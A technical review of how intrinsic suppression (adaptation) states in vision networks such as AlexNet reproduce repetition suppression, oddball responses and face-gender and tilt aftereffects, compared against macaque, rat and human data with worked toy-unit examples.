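Vinken and colleagues gave an adaptation state to every unit in AlexNet except those in the final layer. The input pixels did not adapt, so their network does not model adaptation in the eye's light receptors.

When only one layer had adaptation states, with α and β unchanged, responses fell in that layer, but the peaks of tuning curves moved only in later layers. This is because, for a given adapter, the rule subtracts the same amount from every point on a unit's tuning curve, which lowers the curve without moving its peak. A unit in the next layer adds up inputs that have adapted by different amounts, so its curve can change shape.

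If only AlexNet's fc7 layer has adaptation states, its units will show no peak shifts, however they are tuned. With states in all the layers, the same measurement combines a unit's own suppression with inherited adaptation, the change caused by adapted units in earlier layers. Adding states to one layer at a time separates the two effects.

### What one step stands for

The equations measure time in steps, so α corresponds to a duration only once the experimenter decides how long a step lasts. Vinken and colleagues set one step to 50 milliseconds when they compared AlexNet with recordings from a monkey. In CORnet, one step is one video frame, or 33 milliseconds. Sörensen and colleagues instead estimated the duration from human behaviour. With adaptation, two steps of BLnext best matched people's reports when each image lasted 13 milliseconds.

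All three studies used an α of 0.96, which halves the suppression in about 17 blank steps. That is 0.85 seconds in the comparison with the monkey, 0.57 seconds in CORnet and, if two steps always equal 13 milliseconds, about 0.11 seconds in BLnext. The same α can therefore describe adaptation that lasts about eight times as long in one study as in another.

The number of steps matters as much as their length. For comparisons with neural recordings, Vinken and colleagues showed the adapter for only five steps before the 10 blank ones. In the single-unit example, the test response is 0.92 after five adapter steps and 0.73 after 100. With one step each for the adapter, the blank and the test, the response would be 0.97, and an experimenter might conclude that the network barely adapts. In the face experiments, other numbers of steps gave qualitatively similar results, which is a useful check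 to report.

Studies also differ in how far a signal travels in one step. In AlexNet an image passes through every layer in one step, whereas in CORnet it moves up one stage per step. If an experimenter presents an image to CORnet for one step and reads the last stage immediately, the activity there reflects earlier frames. The experimenter also has to reset the states between trials, or each adapter will affect later trials.

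### Layer normalization in transformers

All of these networks are convolutional. In a vision transformer, the same rule can leave later layers unaffected because of layer normalization. For each patch of the image, this operation takes the numbers in the network's shared stream and rescales them:

*y*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Layer normalization cancels any suppression that is equal across all the units, whether it subtracts or divides. It subtracts the mean of the patch's current values and divides by their standard deviation. For example, three units with values of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If adaptation subtracts 0.5 from each value, the mean also drops by 0.5 and the normalized values stay the same. They also stay the same if adaptation halves each value, because the standard deviation halves too. The learned scale and offset applied afterwards do not change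 this. Some transformers use a variant that does not subtract the mean, and this variant cancels only equal scaling.

Repeating an image produces this kind of equal scaling. Suppose an experimenter adds states just before one normalization step and presents the same image for 100 time steps. The intrinsic suppression rule reduces every unit to 59% of its drive, so the three values become 0.59, 1.18 and 1.76. Normalization turns these back into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The experimenter will see strong suppression in the units before normalization, but the next layer receives the same input as it would without the adapter. A blank interval doesn't change this, because the units also recover in proportion.

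An adapter that differs from the test image would generally change the next layer's response to the test image, because it suppresses the units in different proportions. Repeating an image would not change that response. In repetition suppression, however, repeating an image weakens the response.

When units adapt unevenly, normalization can also change the values of units that have not adapted. If only the third unit adapts and its value falls from 3 to 2, the normalized values become −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. The second unit's normalized value has risen from 0 to 0.71, although that unit has not adapted. An experimenter reading the values after normalization could mistake this for an increase in the unit's response.

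Batch normalization, which is common in convolutional networks, does not cause these problems in testing mode because its means and standard deviations are fixed, but experimenters may still have to choose which normalization values to use. Sörensen and colleagues made BLnext from a network that had learned separate values for each of eight steps. They used the fourth step's values at every step so that BLnext could process longer sequences.

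In a transformer, the experimenter can avoid full cancellation by placing the states on the hidden units of the small network inside each block, which have their own nonlinearity. The block adds this network's output to the stream, which also carries the signal from earlier blocks. Suppressing the hidden units equally changes the balance between the output and the earlier signal, so normalization no longer cancels the suppression completely. The effect may still be weak. If the stream already carries a value of 4 and the block adds 1, reducing the block's contribution by 41%, to 0.59, lowers the total from 5 to 4.59, a drop of only 8%.

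Values in the stream can be negative, and no rectifier follows them. If the experimenter adds states directly to the stream, the rule pulls negative values up toward zero and positive values down. When the drive stops, a unit that had settled at 0.59 swings to −0.41, whereas a unit in AlexNet would output zero. The β that works in AlexNet may therefore not suit a transformer. Before interpreting a null result, an experimenter should compare the normalized values with and without an adapter to check whether the adaptation reaches the next layer.

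## Testing units with repeated images

Once a network's units have adaptation states, the simplest test is to show the network the same image twice. The suppression rule guarantees that an active unit will respond less the second time. Many neurons in the visual cortex also show a larger drop in response for a repeated image than for a new one, which the rule does not guarantee.

### Repetition and alternation trials

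Each trial consists of an adapter, a blank gap and a test image. In a repetition trial the test image is the same as the adapter, and in an alternation trial it is different. The experimenter averages the responses to the test image over many trials of each kind and subtracts the repetition average from the alternation average. A positive difference is called repetition suppression. Every image should appear in both kinds of trial, because otherwise a difference between the images could look like an effect of repetition.

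The drop in a unit's response from the first image to the second is a poor substitute for this measure, because part of the drop can also occur with a new image. Suppose a unit's response is 10 to the adapter, 6 when the adapter is repeated and 8 to a new image. The response drops by 4 for the repeated image, but it also drops by 2 for the new one, so only 2 of the 4 points are specific to the repeated image.

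Both comparisons are still worth reporting. Vinken and colleagues also ran repetition and alternation trials on their small network with lateral recurrence, after training it to recognize drawings hidden in noise. The network's responses were lower for repeated drawings than for new ones, as in the brain. But in its third and fourth layers, the second drawing produced a stronger response than the first whether or not it was a repeat, which the difference between trial types alone would not have shown.

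### AlexNet and a macaque face patch

Vinken and colleagues (2020) compared AlexNet, a vision network from 2012, with neurons in the macaque's middle lateral face patch. Most neurons in this part of the inferior temporal cortex respond more to faces than to other objects.

*Complex and adaptive representations in rat and macaque visual cortex* (Vinken, 2017) describes the original recordings. A monkey saw pairs of computer-generated faces, each for 250 milliseconds, with a 500-millisecond gap. For the alternation trials, in which the face changed, Vinken sorted 50,000 faces into pairs that looked as different as possible. In 97 neurons, the response to the second face was about 18% lower than the response to the first when the face repeated, and about 8% lower when it changed.

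In AlexNet, each face lasted five steps and the gap lasted ten. The researchers averaged the activations of all 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer, conv5, and scaled the responses of both the network and the neurons to their peaks. The average difference between alternation and repetition trials was 0.07 for the units (standard deviation 0.12) and 0.11 for the neurons (standard deviation 0.15). Both standard deviations were larger than the averages, so individual units and neurons varied widely.

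The network matches the neurons less closely than the two averages suggest. The 0.07 difference comes from conv5, which showed a larger difference for these faces than any other AlexNet layer, so it is not typical of the network. The neurons' responses also had a second peak that the network did not reproduce.

One possible reason for the smaller effect in AlexNet is that the recorded neurons were mostly face-selective, whereas conv5 contains units of every kind. Vinken and colleagues checked this by selecting the 2,777 conv5 units that responded far more to faces than to objects. The difference in these units was 0.06, still smaller than in the recorded neurons.

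The researchers suspected instead that the faces were too similar. If two faces excite nearly the same units, an alternation trial is almost a repetition trial. Photographs of varied scenes and objects did produce a considerably larger difference. In most layers, pairs of photographs that evoked more similar activity before adaptation also produced slightly more suppression, which supports the researchers' explanation. Conv5, the layer they had compared with the monkey, did not show this pattern, and they could not explain why.

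### Where stimulus specificity comes from

Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex adapt more when an image is repeated than when it follows a different image that excited them equally. A neuron's own past activity cannot explain this difference. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* suggests that the extra suppression may reflect the selectivity of the neuron's inputs rather than of its output.

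Three invented units show how this could work. Unit A responds only to image A, and unit B only to image B. Both feed unit C with a weight of 1, so C's initial response to either image is 1. All three units follow the intrinsic suppression rule with the AlexNet settings. The network receives image A for 100 steps, a blank for 10, and then one of the two images.

Unit A has partly recovered by then and responds to its image with 0.726. Unit B was silent throughout, so it still responds to image B with 1. C was active during the adapter too, and its own state now subtracts 0.162 from whatever it receives. Its responses are therefore:

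- Image A: 0.726 − 0.162, or about 0.56
- Image B: 1 − 0.162, or about 0.84

C's own suppression is the same for both images. The whole difference of about 0.27 comes from unit A. Removing the adaptation states from some of the units confirms this:

| Units with adaptation states | C's response to image A | C's response to image B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| C only | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A and B only | 0.73 | 1 |
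| A, B and C | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The size of the difference depends on the length of the exposure. With five adapter steps, as in the face experiment, C would give 0.84 to image A and 0.92 to image B, a difference of 0.08. The small effect in AlexNet may therefore be due as much to the short exposure as to the similarity of the faces.

Recordings from the brain also suggest that a neuron's past firing is not enough to explain its adaptation. In *Rapid face adaptation distributes representation in inferior-temporal cortex across time*, Vahabie, Dehaqani and colleagues (2017) analysed 674 neurons in two monkeys that watched a rapid stream of images. They compared responses to a face that followed another face with responses to a face that followed a non-face image. The responses differed even when the non-face image had strongly excited the neuron.

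Vahabie and colleagues' results are more complicated than the three-unit example, however. Peak responses fell in the neurons most selective for faces, but most other neurons responded more to a face when the previous image was also a face. They attribute the increase to disinhibition, in which adapted neurons inhibit their neighbours less. They also tested repetition of the category rather than of a particular image, since the second face could differ from the first.

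### Rare images in a sequence

In a repetition trial, the adapter comes immediately before the test image. An oddball test checks whether suppression builds up over a longer sequence and persists when other images come in between. One image, the standard, makes up 90% of the sequence, and another, the deviant, the other 10%. The two images then swap roles, so the experimenter can compare responses to the same image when it is common and when it is rare.

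In a third condition, the equiprobable control, ten images each make up 10% of the sequence. Each image is as rare as a deviant, but no other image is common enough to make it stand out. Researchers therefore often interpret a stronger response to the deviant than to the control as a sign of surprise.

Vinken ran this test on rats, recording from the primary visual cortex (V1) and the latero-intermediate area (LI), a later stage of the visual pathway. Each sequence contained 100 images, each shown for 300 milliseconds, with gaps of the same length. A second version kept the image the same and varied its position on the screen. The table gives the estimated responses as percentages of the control response.

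| Area and version | Recording sites | Standard | Deviant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V1, different images | 55 | 57% | 101% |
| LI, different images | 48 | 32% | 135% |
| LI, different positions | 44 | 14% | 124% |

Vinken and colleagues simulated the version with different images in AlexNet. The network also responded less to the standard than to the deviant, and the difference grew from layer to layer, much as it did from V1 to LI. In higher layers, the deviant also produced a stronger response than the control.

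The three-unit example shows why the effect can grow with depth. After the long exposure to image A, unit A's response to that image is 27% below its original level, and unit C's is 44% below because C inherits unit A's reduction and adds its own.

In this example, suppression lasts no longer in deeper layers, because every state decays at the same rate. *Temporal dynamics of short term neural adaptation across human visual cortex*, however, reports that in people, recorded with electrodes inside the skull, responses to repeated images recovered more slowly in higher visual areas than in the first three, V1 to V3. A model that uses the same α in every layer may therefore need slower decay in its later layers to match human recordings.

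### A strong response to the deviant without expectation

AlexNet with adaptation states has no mechanism for predicting the next image. Vinken and colleagues therefore explain its stronger response to the deviant by cross-stimulus adaptation, in which one image reduces the response to another that shares some of its features. The control sequence contains more images that share features with the deviant.

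In the rat experiment, Vinken usually paired a grating with a texture as standard and deviant for each recording site. The control sequence added four more gratings and four more textures. A grating used as the deviant therefore appeared among textures, but in the control it also appeared among other gratings.

Suppose a unit receives a drive of 1 from one particular grating, 0.5 from the other four gratings and nothing from textures. Images and blanks last six steps each, and the unit follows the AlexNet rule. Once the sequence is well under way, the unit's average response at the onset of that grating is:

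- 0.97 when the grating is the deviant, because the textures between its appearances let the unit recover
- 0.92 in the control, because the other gratings keep the unit partly suppressed
- 0.79 when the grating is the standard

The order is the same as in the recordings from LI, although the unit stores only a running average of its own activity. A stronger response to the deviant than to the control is therefore not sufficient evidence that a system encodes expectations.

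The rats' neurons may still signal surprise, because the AlexNet study did not simulate the version with different positions. Vinken designed that version to reduce cross-stimulus adaptation by placing most of the control images where they barely excited the recorded neurons. Responses to the control no longer declined over the sequence, yet the deviant still produced a response of 124%. Vinken concluded that LI signals surprise.

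After five or more standards in a row, the deviant produced a stronger response in LI than the first image of the sequence. This is also hard to explain by suppression alone. Suppressing the recorded neurons could not raise their response above its unadapted level, though suppressing other neurons that inhibit them could. The first image was also an imperfect baseline, because it followed a burst of random patterns that may have lowered the response to it.

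Evidence from monkeys suggests that repetition suppression does not reflect fulfilled expectations. In the face experiment, Vinken made repeats common in some blocks of trials (75%) and rare in others (25%). If expectation were responsible, suppression should have been stronger where repeats were common, but it was about 10% in both kinds of block. By Vinken's calculation, the data from the 97 neurons favoured no effect of repetition frequency by about nine to one.

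The review *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* argues that the experiment recorded from the wrong area. Neurons in the middle lateral face patch distinguish views of a face but show little or no selectivity for whose face it is, and every face in the experiment had the same frontal view. The review recommends recording from a later face patch. This objection limits what the result shows about expectation in general, but the neurons still showed repetition suppression without any sign of an expectation effect.

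### Controls for a repetition test

A unit may show more suppression after a repeated image because that image drove it more strongly than the other adapter did. To control for this, Vinken and colleagues paired each test image with a different image as an alternative adapter and kept only units that responded to both with more than 20% of their maximum. They then plotted the difference in suppression against the difference in the responses to the two adapters and fitted a line. The line's value where the two responses are equal estimates the extra suppression from a repeat.

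In the first layer, the difference in suppression was proportional to the difference in drive, as the rule predicts when the inputs do not adapt. In deeper layers, especially the first two fully connected ones, repeating an image produced extra suppression even when the drive was equal. This is the best evidence that AlexNet reproduces the stimulus specificity of macaque neurons, and it comes from 1,000 pairs of photographs rather than one set of faces.

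**Adaptation in one layer at a time.** In the three-unit example, C shows no specificity if only C adapts. When Vinken and colleagues gave adaptation states to only one layer of AlexNet, the difference between deviant and standard no longer grew across the layers. The growth therefore requires suppression at several stages, not just suppression passed on from one early layer.

**Untrained weights.** Running the same tests on an AlexNet with random weights would separate the effect of training from the effects of the suppression rule and the network's wiring. Vinken and colleagues did not report this control. The three-unit example requires no learning, because specificity appears whenever two images excite different units in an earlier layer. Different images also excite partly different units in a network with random weights, so an untrained network would probably show some specificity too.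 The more useful result would be how much training increases it. Without that comparison, there is no basis for attributing AlexNet's repetition suppression to the features it learned.

### Later tests of the mechanism

Even if intrinsic suppression is sufficient to produce an effect in a network, the brain may produce the same effect in another way. Kuravi and Vogels (2018), in *GABAergic and cholinergic modulation of repetition suppression in inferior temporal cortex*, tested one alternative, local inhibition, by injecting the cortex of awake macaques with a drug that blocks a major type of inhibitory receptor. If local inhibition through these receptors caused repetition suppression, the drug should have weakened it, but the suppression increased. This is compatible with the idea that neurons in this area inherit much of their suppression from their inputs, as unit C does.

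The more recent *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT* also uses the AlexNet model, but fits the adaptation settings of conv5 to individual macaque neurons, whereas the 2020 study used the same settings for every unit. It combines the model with optogenetics, in which light activates neurons genetically modified to respond to it. The aim is to determine whether a neuron's response declines while an image is shown because of its own fatigue or suppression from other neurons. This tests the model's central assumption more directly than another comparison of averages would, but it concerns the response to a single image rather than repetition suppression.

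The newer networks that use the suppression rule, CORnet and BLnext, addressed different questions, so they do not replicate the repetition result either.

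## Testing for aftereffects and shifted tuning curves

Adaptation can change the size of a response, as in repetition suppression, but it can also change what a set of responses indicates about an image, which people experience as an aftereffect. Vinken and colleagues looked for two human aftereffects in AlexNet. One was the tilt aftereffect, and the other was a face aftereffect in which a gender-neutral face looks more female after a long look at a male face and more male after a female one.

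### The face-gender experiment

The stimuli were the same 101 faces as in the tuning measurements, numbered from 0% (male) to 100% (female). Vinken and colleagues followed the same steps for each layer:

1. Record the responsive units' activations for every face, without an adapter.
2. Train a classifier on these activations to tell male faces from female ones. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the face is female.
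3. Present an adapter face for 100 time steps, a uniform grey image for 10 and then a test face.
4. Apply the same classifier, unchanged, to the new activations and find the decision boundary, the face for which the probability is 50%.

Before adaptation, the boundary lay near the middle of the series. After the fully male adapter, the boundary in layer fc7 moved about 30 percentage points toward the male end, so a face about 20% of the way from that end now counted as neutral. This shift moved the judgement of a given face away from the adapter. For example, the classifier called a 40% face male before adaptation and female afterward. Human judgements also shift away from the adapter.

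In a control condition, adapting to the neutral 50% face did not move the boundary, so a general loss of activity is not enough to shift it to one side.

The same procedure worked for gratings, with a classifier for left and right tilt. In conv5, an adapter tilted 29 degrees to the right moved the boundary by 10 degrees toward the adapter, and a vertical adapter had no effect. The 10-degree shift is in the same direction as the human tilt aftereffect but much larger. The procedure could not be used on the fully connected layers because their activations were nearly the same for gratings at −10 and +10 degrees. Vinken and colleagues suspect this is because AlexNet's training included mirror images of the photographs.

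### Two units are enough to move the boundary

The boundary shift does not require a deep network. Let *m* be a face's position in the series, from 0 (male) to 1 (female). Suppose unit M responds with 1 − *m* and unit F with *m*, and the classifier calls a face female when F's response is larger. The boundary is then at *m* = 0.50.

Adapting to *m* = 0 drives unit M with 1 and leaves unit F silent. With the AlexNet settings, the suppression rule then subtracts 0.27 from M's response at the test. The new boundary is where the two responses are equal:

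*m* = (1 − *m*) − 0.27, so *m* = 0.73/2, or about 0.36

Adapting to *m* = 0.5 drives both units with 0.5, and the rule later subtracts 0.14 from each. The subtractions cancel, and the boundary stays at 0.50.

AlexNet's shift in fc7 is about twice as large as the shift in this example. The shift grew gradually across the network's layers, and this growth required suppression in more than one layer. But the shift was already present in conv1, the first layer, where the units are far from encoding gender. Faces that vary in gender also vary in the position and contrast of many small edges, which a classifier can use.

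### Why the classifier must stay frozen

If the experimenter trained a new classifier on the two units' responses after the male adapter, again with the correct labels, the classifier would learn to add 0.27 to M's response before comparing it with F's, and the boundary would return to 0.50. The measured aftereffect would be zero, even though the units had adapted exactly as before.

Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009), in *Is the Homunculus "Aware" of Sensory Adaptation?*, compared two decoders on a model of 100 noisy neurons tuned to direction of motion. Adaptation reduced the gain of neurons that preferred directions near the adapter, by up to 85%. The "aware" decoder accounted for this reduction, while the "unaware" decoder used the original tuning curves. Over 10,000 simulated trials for each test, the aware decoder showed no bias, and the unaware decoder showed a large bias away from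 the adapter, as people do.

Every unaware decoder that Seriès and colleagues tried produced a repulsive bias. The aware ones produced no bias, a very small one or, in the case of a decoder that picked the most active neuron after correcting for gain, a bias in the wrong direction. A frozen classifier is therefore a reasonable model of how the brain decodes its own visual responses, though they note that nobody knows how it does this. They also list other ways a decoder could become biased, such as having too few neurons.

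People's reports do not always follow the responses in their visual cortex. Sheehan and Serences, in *Sensory readout accounts for adaptation*, recorded functional MRI responses while people judged orientations after a delay. The reports were biased toward the previous orientation, but the response patterns in visual cortex were biased away from it. A boundary shift in a network therefore depends on both the activations and the decoder applied to them, and an experimenter should report both.

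### Comparing the network's shift with people's

*Similar neural adaptation mechanisms underlying face gender and tilt aftereffects* (Zhao, Seriès and colleagues, 2011) measured both aftereffects in people as boundary shifts, so its data are easy to compare with AlexNet's. Participants looked at an adapter for 30 seconds, with a 5-second top-up before each test, and then judged whether a face was male or female or whether a grating leaned left or right.

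Their 501 faces ran from −2.5 to +2.5 on a scale that puts the average male face at −0.5 and the average female face at +0.5. The aftereffect grew as the adapter became more extreme, then shrank. Averaged over the six participants, it was significantly smaller for adapters at ±2.5 than at ±1.5. Tilt aftereffects also grow and then shrink, although the two participants in the tilt experiment showed the largest effects for adapters only 5 to 10 degrees from vertical.

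The decline at the extremes suggests that each neuron responds to a limited range of faces, so a very masculine adapter leaves the neurons that respond to nearly neutral faces unadapted. The two-unit example has no such decline. M's response keeps rising toward the male end, so the shift grows steadily with the adapter's distance from neutral. The faces shown to AlexNet covered only the range between the two averages, where the effect should grow under either kind of tuning. Running a wider series of faces through the network would distinguish the two kinds of tuning.

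Zhao and colleagues also checked whether adaptation to small image details could explain their result. Two participants adapted to faces made from 20% of the photographs and saw test faces made from the other 80%. Another participant saw test faces at half the width and height of the adapters. The aftereffect persisted in both cases but was weaker when the size changed. In the AlexNet experiment, adapters and test faces came from the same series, so much of the shift could come from adaptation to matching edges. Changing the size of the test face would be a simple control.

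A more demanding test uses images for which local and global adaptation predict different aftereffects. Morgenstern, Storrs and colleagues did this with outlines of invented animal-like shapes in *The statistics of natural shapes predict high-level aftereffects in human vision* (2023). Their local models tilted or displaced each part of the outline according to the nearest part of the adapter. Their global model moved the whole shape away from the adapter in a 22-dimensional space derived from about 25,000 animal outlines. The global model predicted people's judgements substantially better. Experimenters could compare a network's layers in the same way, by choosing adapters for which conv1 and fc7 predict different boundary shifts.

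### Steeper slopes and better discrimination

The neutral adapter left the boundary in place but made the classifier's probabilities change more steeply around it. The slope of the curve rose by 29% in fc7, from 0.077 to 0.099. It fell by 3% in conv1 and rose by 9% to 31% in the layers between conv1 and fc7.

This result bears on the renormalization theory of face aftereffects, which holds that the visual system stores an average face as a norm and that adaptation moves the norm toward the adapter. An adapter that already matches the norm should therefore have no effect. Vinken and colleagues point out that AlexNet's steeper slope is inconsistent with this and suggests that faces on both sides of the neutral adapter move away from it. They cite earlier human experiments that also found this repulsion rather than renormalization.

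A separate test measured discrimination. A linear formula, fitted to the activations before adaptation, estimated each face's position in the series. The test compared how much this estimate changed from one face to the next before and after adaptation. An after-to-before ratio above 1 means that the estimates for two faces differ more after adaptation. In fc7, the ratio was above 1 for faces similar to the adapter and below 1 for faces far from it. Human observers also get better at discriminating gender near the adapting face.

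The two-unit example reproduces only part of this. Suppose the estimate is (F − M + 1)/2, which equals *m* before adaptation. After the male adapter, M is silent for faces above 0.73, so only F's response still changes there, and the estimate changes half as fast as before. Below 0.73, it changes as fast as before. Discrimination therefore gets worse far from the adapter but doesn't improve near it. Similarly, when only one layer of AlexNet had adaptation states, discrimination far from the adapter got worse in that layer, but discrimination near the adapter improved only in later layers. Compared with a boundary shift, improved discrimination is therefore better evidence that adaptation has changed how later layers combine their inputs.

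The network's ratio is not the same as a human discrimination threshold, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect. Seriès and colleagues show that the threshold depends on two things:

threshold = *D* × σ / (1 + *b*′)

Here *D* is set by how often the observer must be right, σ is the trial-to-trial variation in the observer's estimates, and *b*′ is how quickly the bias changes from one stimulus to the next. The ratio in AlexNet corresponds to 1 + *b*′. AlexNet has no noise and therefore no σ. If adaptation stretches the estimates by 20% and σ stays the same, the threshold falls by 17%. If σ also grows by 20%, as it would if the stretching amplified earlier noise, the threshold does not change. To claim better discrimination in the human sense, an experimenter would have to add noise to the network and measure its errors.

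### Units that respond more after adaptation

The rule can only reduce a unit's own response, yet some units in AlexNet responded more after adaptation. In fc7, most responsive units responded less, whatever the adapter. But units that strongly preferred faces of one sex responded more after an adapter of the other sex.

Vinken and colleagues attribute the increase to disinhibition. Suppose that unit G in the next layer receives F's response with a weight of 1 and M's with a weight of −0.5. G's response to the neutral face is then 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A male adapter does not activate G, so G builds up no suppression of its own. But M adapts, and its response to the neutral face falls from 0.5 to 0.23. M therefore inhibits G less, and G's response rises to 0.39.

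Averaged over all faces, the increase appeared only in highly selective units, and only in layers after the first one with adaptation states. Less selective units mostly showed suppression in every layer. Physiologists have often taken such increases in neurons as a sign that recurrent connections are involved. AlexNet has no recurrent connections, so such increases can also arise in a feedforward network with inhibitory weights.

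### Tuning curves that move toward or away from the adapter

The peaks of tuning curves also shifted in the deeper layers, either toward the adapter (attractive shifts) or away from it. Attractive shifts were more common. In the last layers, about half of the adapters produced an attractive shift in the average unit.

Two invented units show how one rule can shift tuning either toward or away from the adapter. Unit P adds two inputs. For gratings at −10, 0 and +10 degrees, the first input's responses are 10, 7 and 2, and the second's are 0, 4 and 8. Unit Q receives an excitatory input with responses of 6, 10 and 13.5 to the same gratings, and subtracts an inhibitory input with responses of 0, 0 and 4. The adapter is at +10 degrees. After adaptation, each input's response to every grating drops by 27% of that input's original response to the adapter, but not below zero.

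| Unit | −10° | 0° | +10° | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P before | 10 | 11 | 10 | 0° |
| P after | 9.5 | 8.3 | 7.3 | −10° |
| Q before | 6 | 10 | 9.5 | 0° |
| Q after | 2.3 | 6.3 | 6.9 | +10° |

P's peak moves away from the adapter because P loses excitation on the adapter's side, while Q's peak moves toward it because Q loses inhibition there. The direction of the shift in a real network therefore depends on the weights feeding into each unit. The table leaves out the units' own suppression, which does not move a peak.

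The direction of the shift also depends on which units the experimenter selects. When Vinken and colleagues grouped units by overall response strength, the tuning of the top fifth shifted away from the adapter on average and the tuning of the bottom fifth shifted toward it, most clearly for gratings. Physiologists are more likely to isolate and record neurons that respond strongly, so their samples may contain too many shifts away from the adapter. An experimenter who compares a network with recordings should apply a similar selection to both.

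### Separating changes in magnitude from changes in tuning

Adaptation changed both the strength of the units' responses and the shape of their tuning curves. To find out which change caused the aftereffects, Vinken and colleagues made two versions of each layer's activations. For the magnitude-only version, they multiplied each unit's original curve by a constant so that its average matched the average after adaptation. For the tuning-only version, they multiplied each adapted curve by a constant that restored the unit's average before adaptation. They then repeated the boundary and discrimination measurements with both versions.

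Changes in magnitude alone moved the boundary further than full adaptation did, and changes in tuning alone moved it less. Changes in tuning alone improved discrimination near the adapter, while changes in magnitude alone improved it for the faces furthest away.

The boundary result also appears in the two-unit example after the male adapter:

| M's responses | Boundary |
| --- | --- |
| Without adaptation | 0.50 |
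| Fully adapted | 0.36 |
| Magnitude change only | 0.35 |
| Tuning change only | 0.48 |

M's peak stays at *m* = 0 in every row. The test counts any change in the shape of a curve as a change in tuning, including the wider range of faces to which M now gives no response, so it is not evidence that moving peaks improve discrimination in AlexNet. It does show that the boundary can shift without any change in tuning, and so without the moving peak that several earlier models required.

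### Models of the tilt aftereffect in the visual cortex

In those earlier models, a shift in a neuron's tuning peak changes perception because the decoder still labels the neuron with its old preferred orientation. Suppose a neuron preferred 10 degrees and, after adaptation to 0 degrees, its peak moves away from the adapter to 15. A line at 15 degrees now excites this neuron most, so the decoder decodes the line as 10 degrees. A repulsive shift in tuning therefore moves perception toward the adapter, and an attractive shift in tuning moves it away.

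In recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats, adaptation moved many tuning curves away from the adapter, by up to 9 degrees. These shifts alone should make perceived orientation move toward the adapter, but in the human tilt aftereffect it moves away. In *The tilt aftereffect and adaptation-induced changes in orientation tuning in visual cortex*, Jin, Dragoi and colleagues explain this repulsion by combining the shifts with suppression. Neurons that prefer orientations near the adapter also respond less, which pushes perceived orientation away from the adapter. In their model, suppression outweighs the tuning shifts, which keep the resulting error small.

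To test the idea, they used the tuning shifts measured in cats to calculate how much suppression would produce the human aftereffect, then compared the result with the suppression recorded in the same neurons. The typical discrepancy was 0.07 to 0.08 of the original response, depending on the decoder, and 0.14 to 0.17 when they left out the tuning shifts. They also predicted the aftereffect from the suppression to within about half a degree, but this is weaker evidence because they had already derived those suppression values from the aftereffect. Another limitation is that the neural data came from anaesthetized cats and the aftereffect data from human observers.

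Suppression drives the repulsion in both AlexNet and this model, but the tuning shifts are mostly attractive in AlexNet and mostly repulsive in the cat recordings. Other recordings contain both kinds of shift. Nemri, Ghisovan and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive behavior of neighboring neurons during adaptation-induced plasticity of orientation tuning*, report that the direction of the shift in cat V1 depends mostly on how long adaptation lasts. In mice, Jeyabalaratnam, Bharmauria and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptation Shifts Preferred Orientation of Tuning Curve in the Mouse Visual Cortex*, found mostly attractive shifts after 12 minutes. Grating size also matters. Large gratings cause attractive shifts, which *Explaining Orientation Adaptation in V1 by Updating the State* attributes to changes in suppression both within and around the area that drives the neuron.

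Recordings vary so much that a network can match some set of them whichever way its tuning peaks move. The shifts also don't identify a mechanism. *Adaptive coding efficiency in recurrent cortical circuits via gain control* (2023) reproduces repulsive shifts in a recurrent network by changing only the neurons' gains and keeping the connections fixed.

### A brief attraction toward the adapter

A recurrent network can produce an aftereffect without any suppression, in the opposite direction to the one suppression produces. Quiroga, Morris and Krekelberg (2019), in *Short-Term Attractive Tilt Aftereffects Predicted by a Recurrent Network Model*, simulated 256 V1 neurons that excite and inhibit one another according to their preferred orientations. An adapter at 20 degrees creates a hill of activity centred on the neurons that prefer 20 degrees. When a test line at 0 degrees replaces the adapter,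 the recurrent connections make the hill move gradually to its new position over several hundred milliseconds. Orientations decoded during this shift are too close to the adapter.

Adding suppression to the model can reverse the predicted aftereffect. The aftereffect is still attractive with the weak, short-lived suppression that follows a brief adapter (20%, recovering over about 100 milliseconds), but it becomes the familiar repulsion with the suppression that builds up over seconds (50%, recovering over about 500 milliseconds).

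Quiroga and colleagues tested the prediction on eight people. The adapter lasted 200 milliseconds and had a new random orientation on every trial, so adaptation to any one orientation could not accumulate. Its stripes were too fine for participants to see their orientation, so participants were unlikely to report it by mistake. When the test grating lasted 50 milliseconds, it appeared tilted toward the adapter, by 3.9 degrees on average. This is the difference between the results for clockwise and counterclockwise adapters, so each adapter accounts for about 2 degrees. Seven of the eight participants showed this attraction, and in four it was individually significant. When the test lasted 100 or 200 milliseconds, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

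Intrinsic suppression does not predict this. If the adapter in the two-unit example lasts only five steps, the boundary moves from 0.50 to 0.46, a smaller but still repulsive shift. Vinken and colleagues accept that recurrent connections probably contribute in about the first 100 milliseconds. A short adapter followed immediately by a short test is therefore a good way to look for recurrent effects in a network that has both mechanisms.

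Varying contrast also tests the suppression rule. Gekas and Mamassian (2025), in *Attractive and repulsive visual aftereffects depend on stimulus contrast*, showed 24 people long series of tilted patches. Repulsion was weaker when either the earlier patches or the test patch had low contrast. The suppression rule explains the effect of the earlier patches, since a faint adapter builds up less suppression, but it has trouble explaining the effect of the test patch. If a low-contrast test halves the responses of M and F, the rule still subtracts 0.27 from M, and the boundary moves to 0.23 instead of 0.36. The example therefore predicts a stronger aftereffect for faint tests, the opposite of the human result. Dividing M's response instead of subtracting from it would make the shift the same at every contrast, which does not match people either. AlexNet may behave differently from these two units,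 which would be easy to test.

### From a layer to a single unit

A boundary shift is a property of a layer together with a decoder. AlexNet learned to name objects, and the judgement of gender comes from the classifier that the experimenter added. The classifier can also show an aftereffect that no single unit shows, as the responses to the neutral face in the two-unit example make clear:

| Response to the neutral face | No adapter | After the male adapter | After the female adapter |
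| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit M | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Unit F | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| F − M, used by the classifier | 0 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Unit G | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0 |

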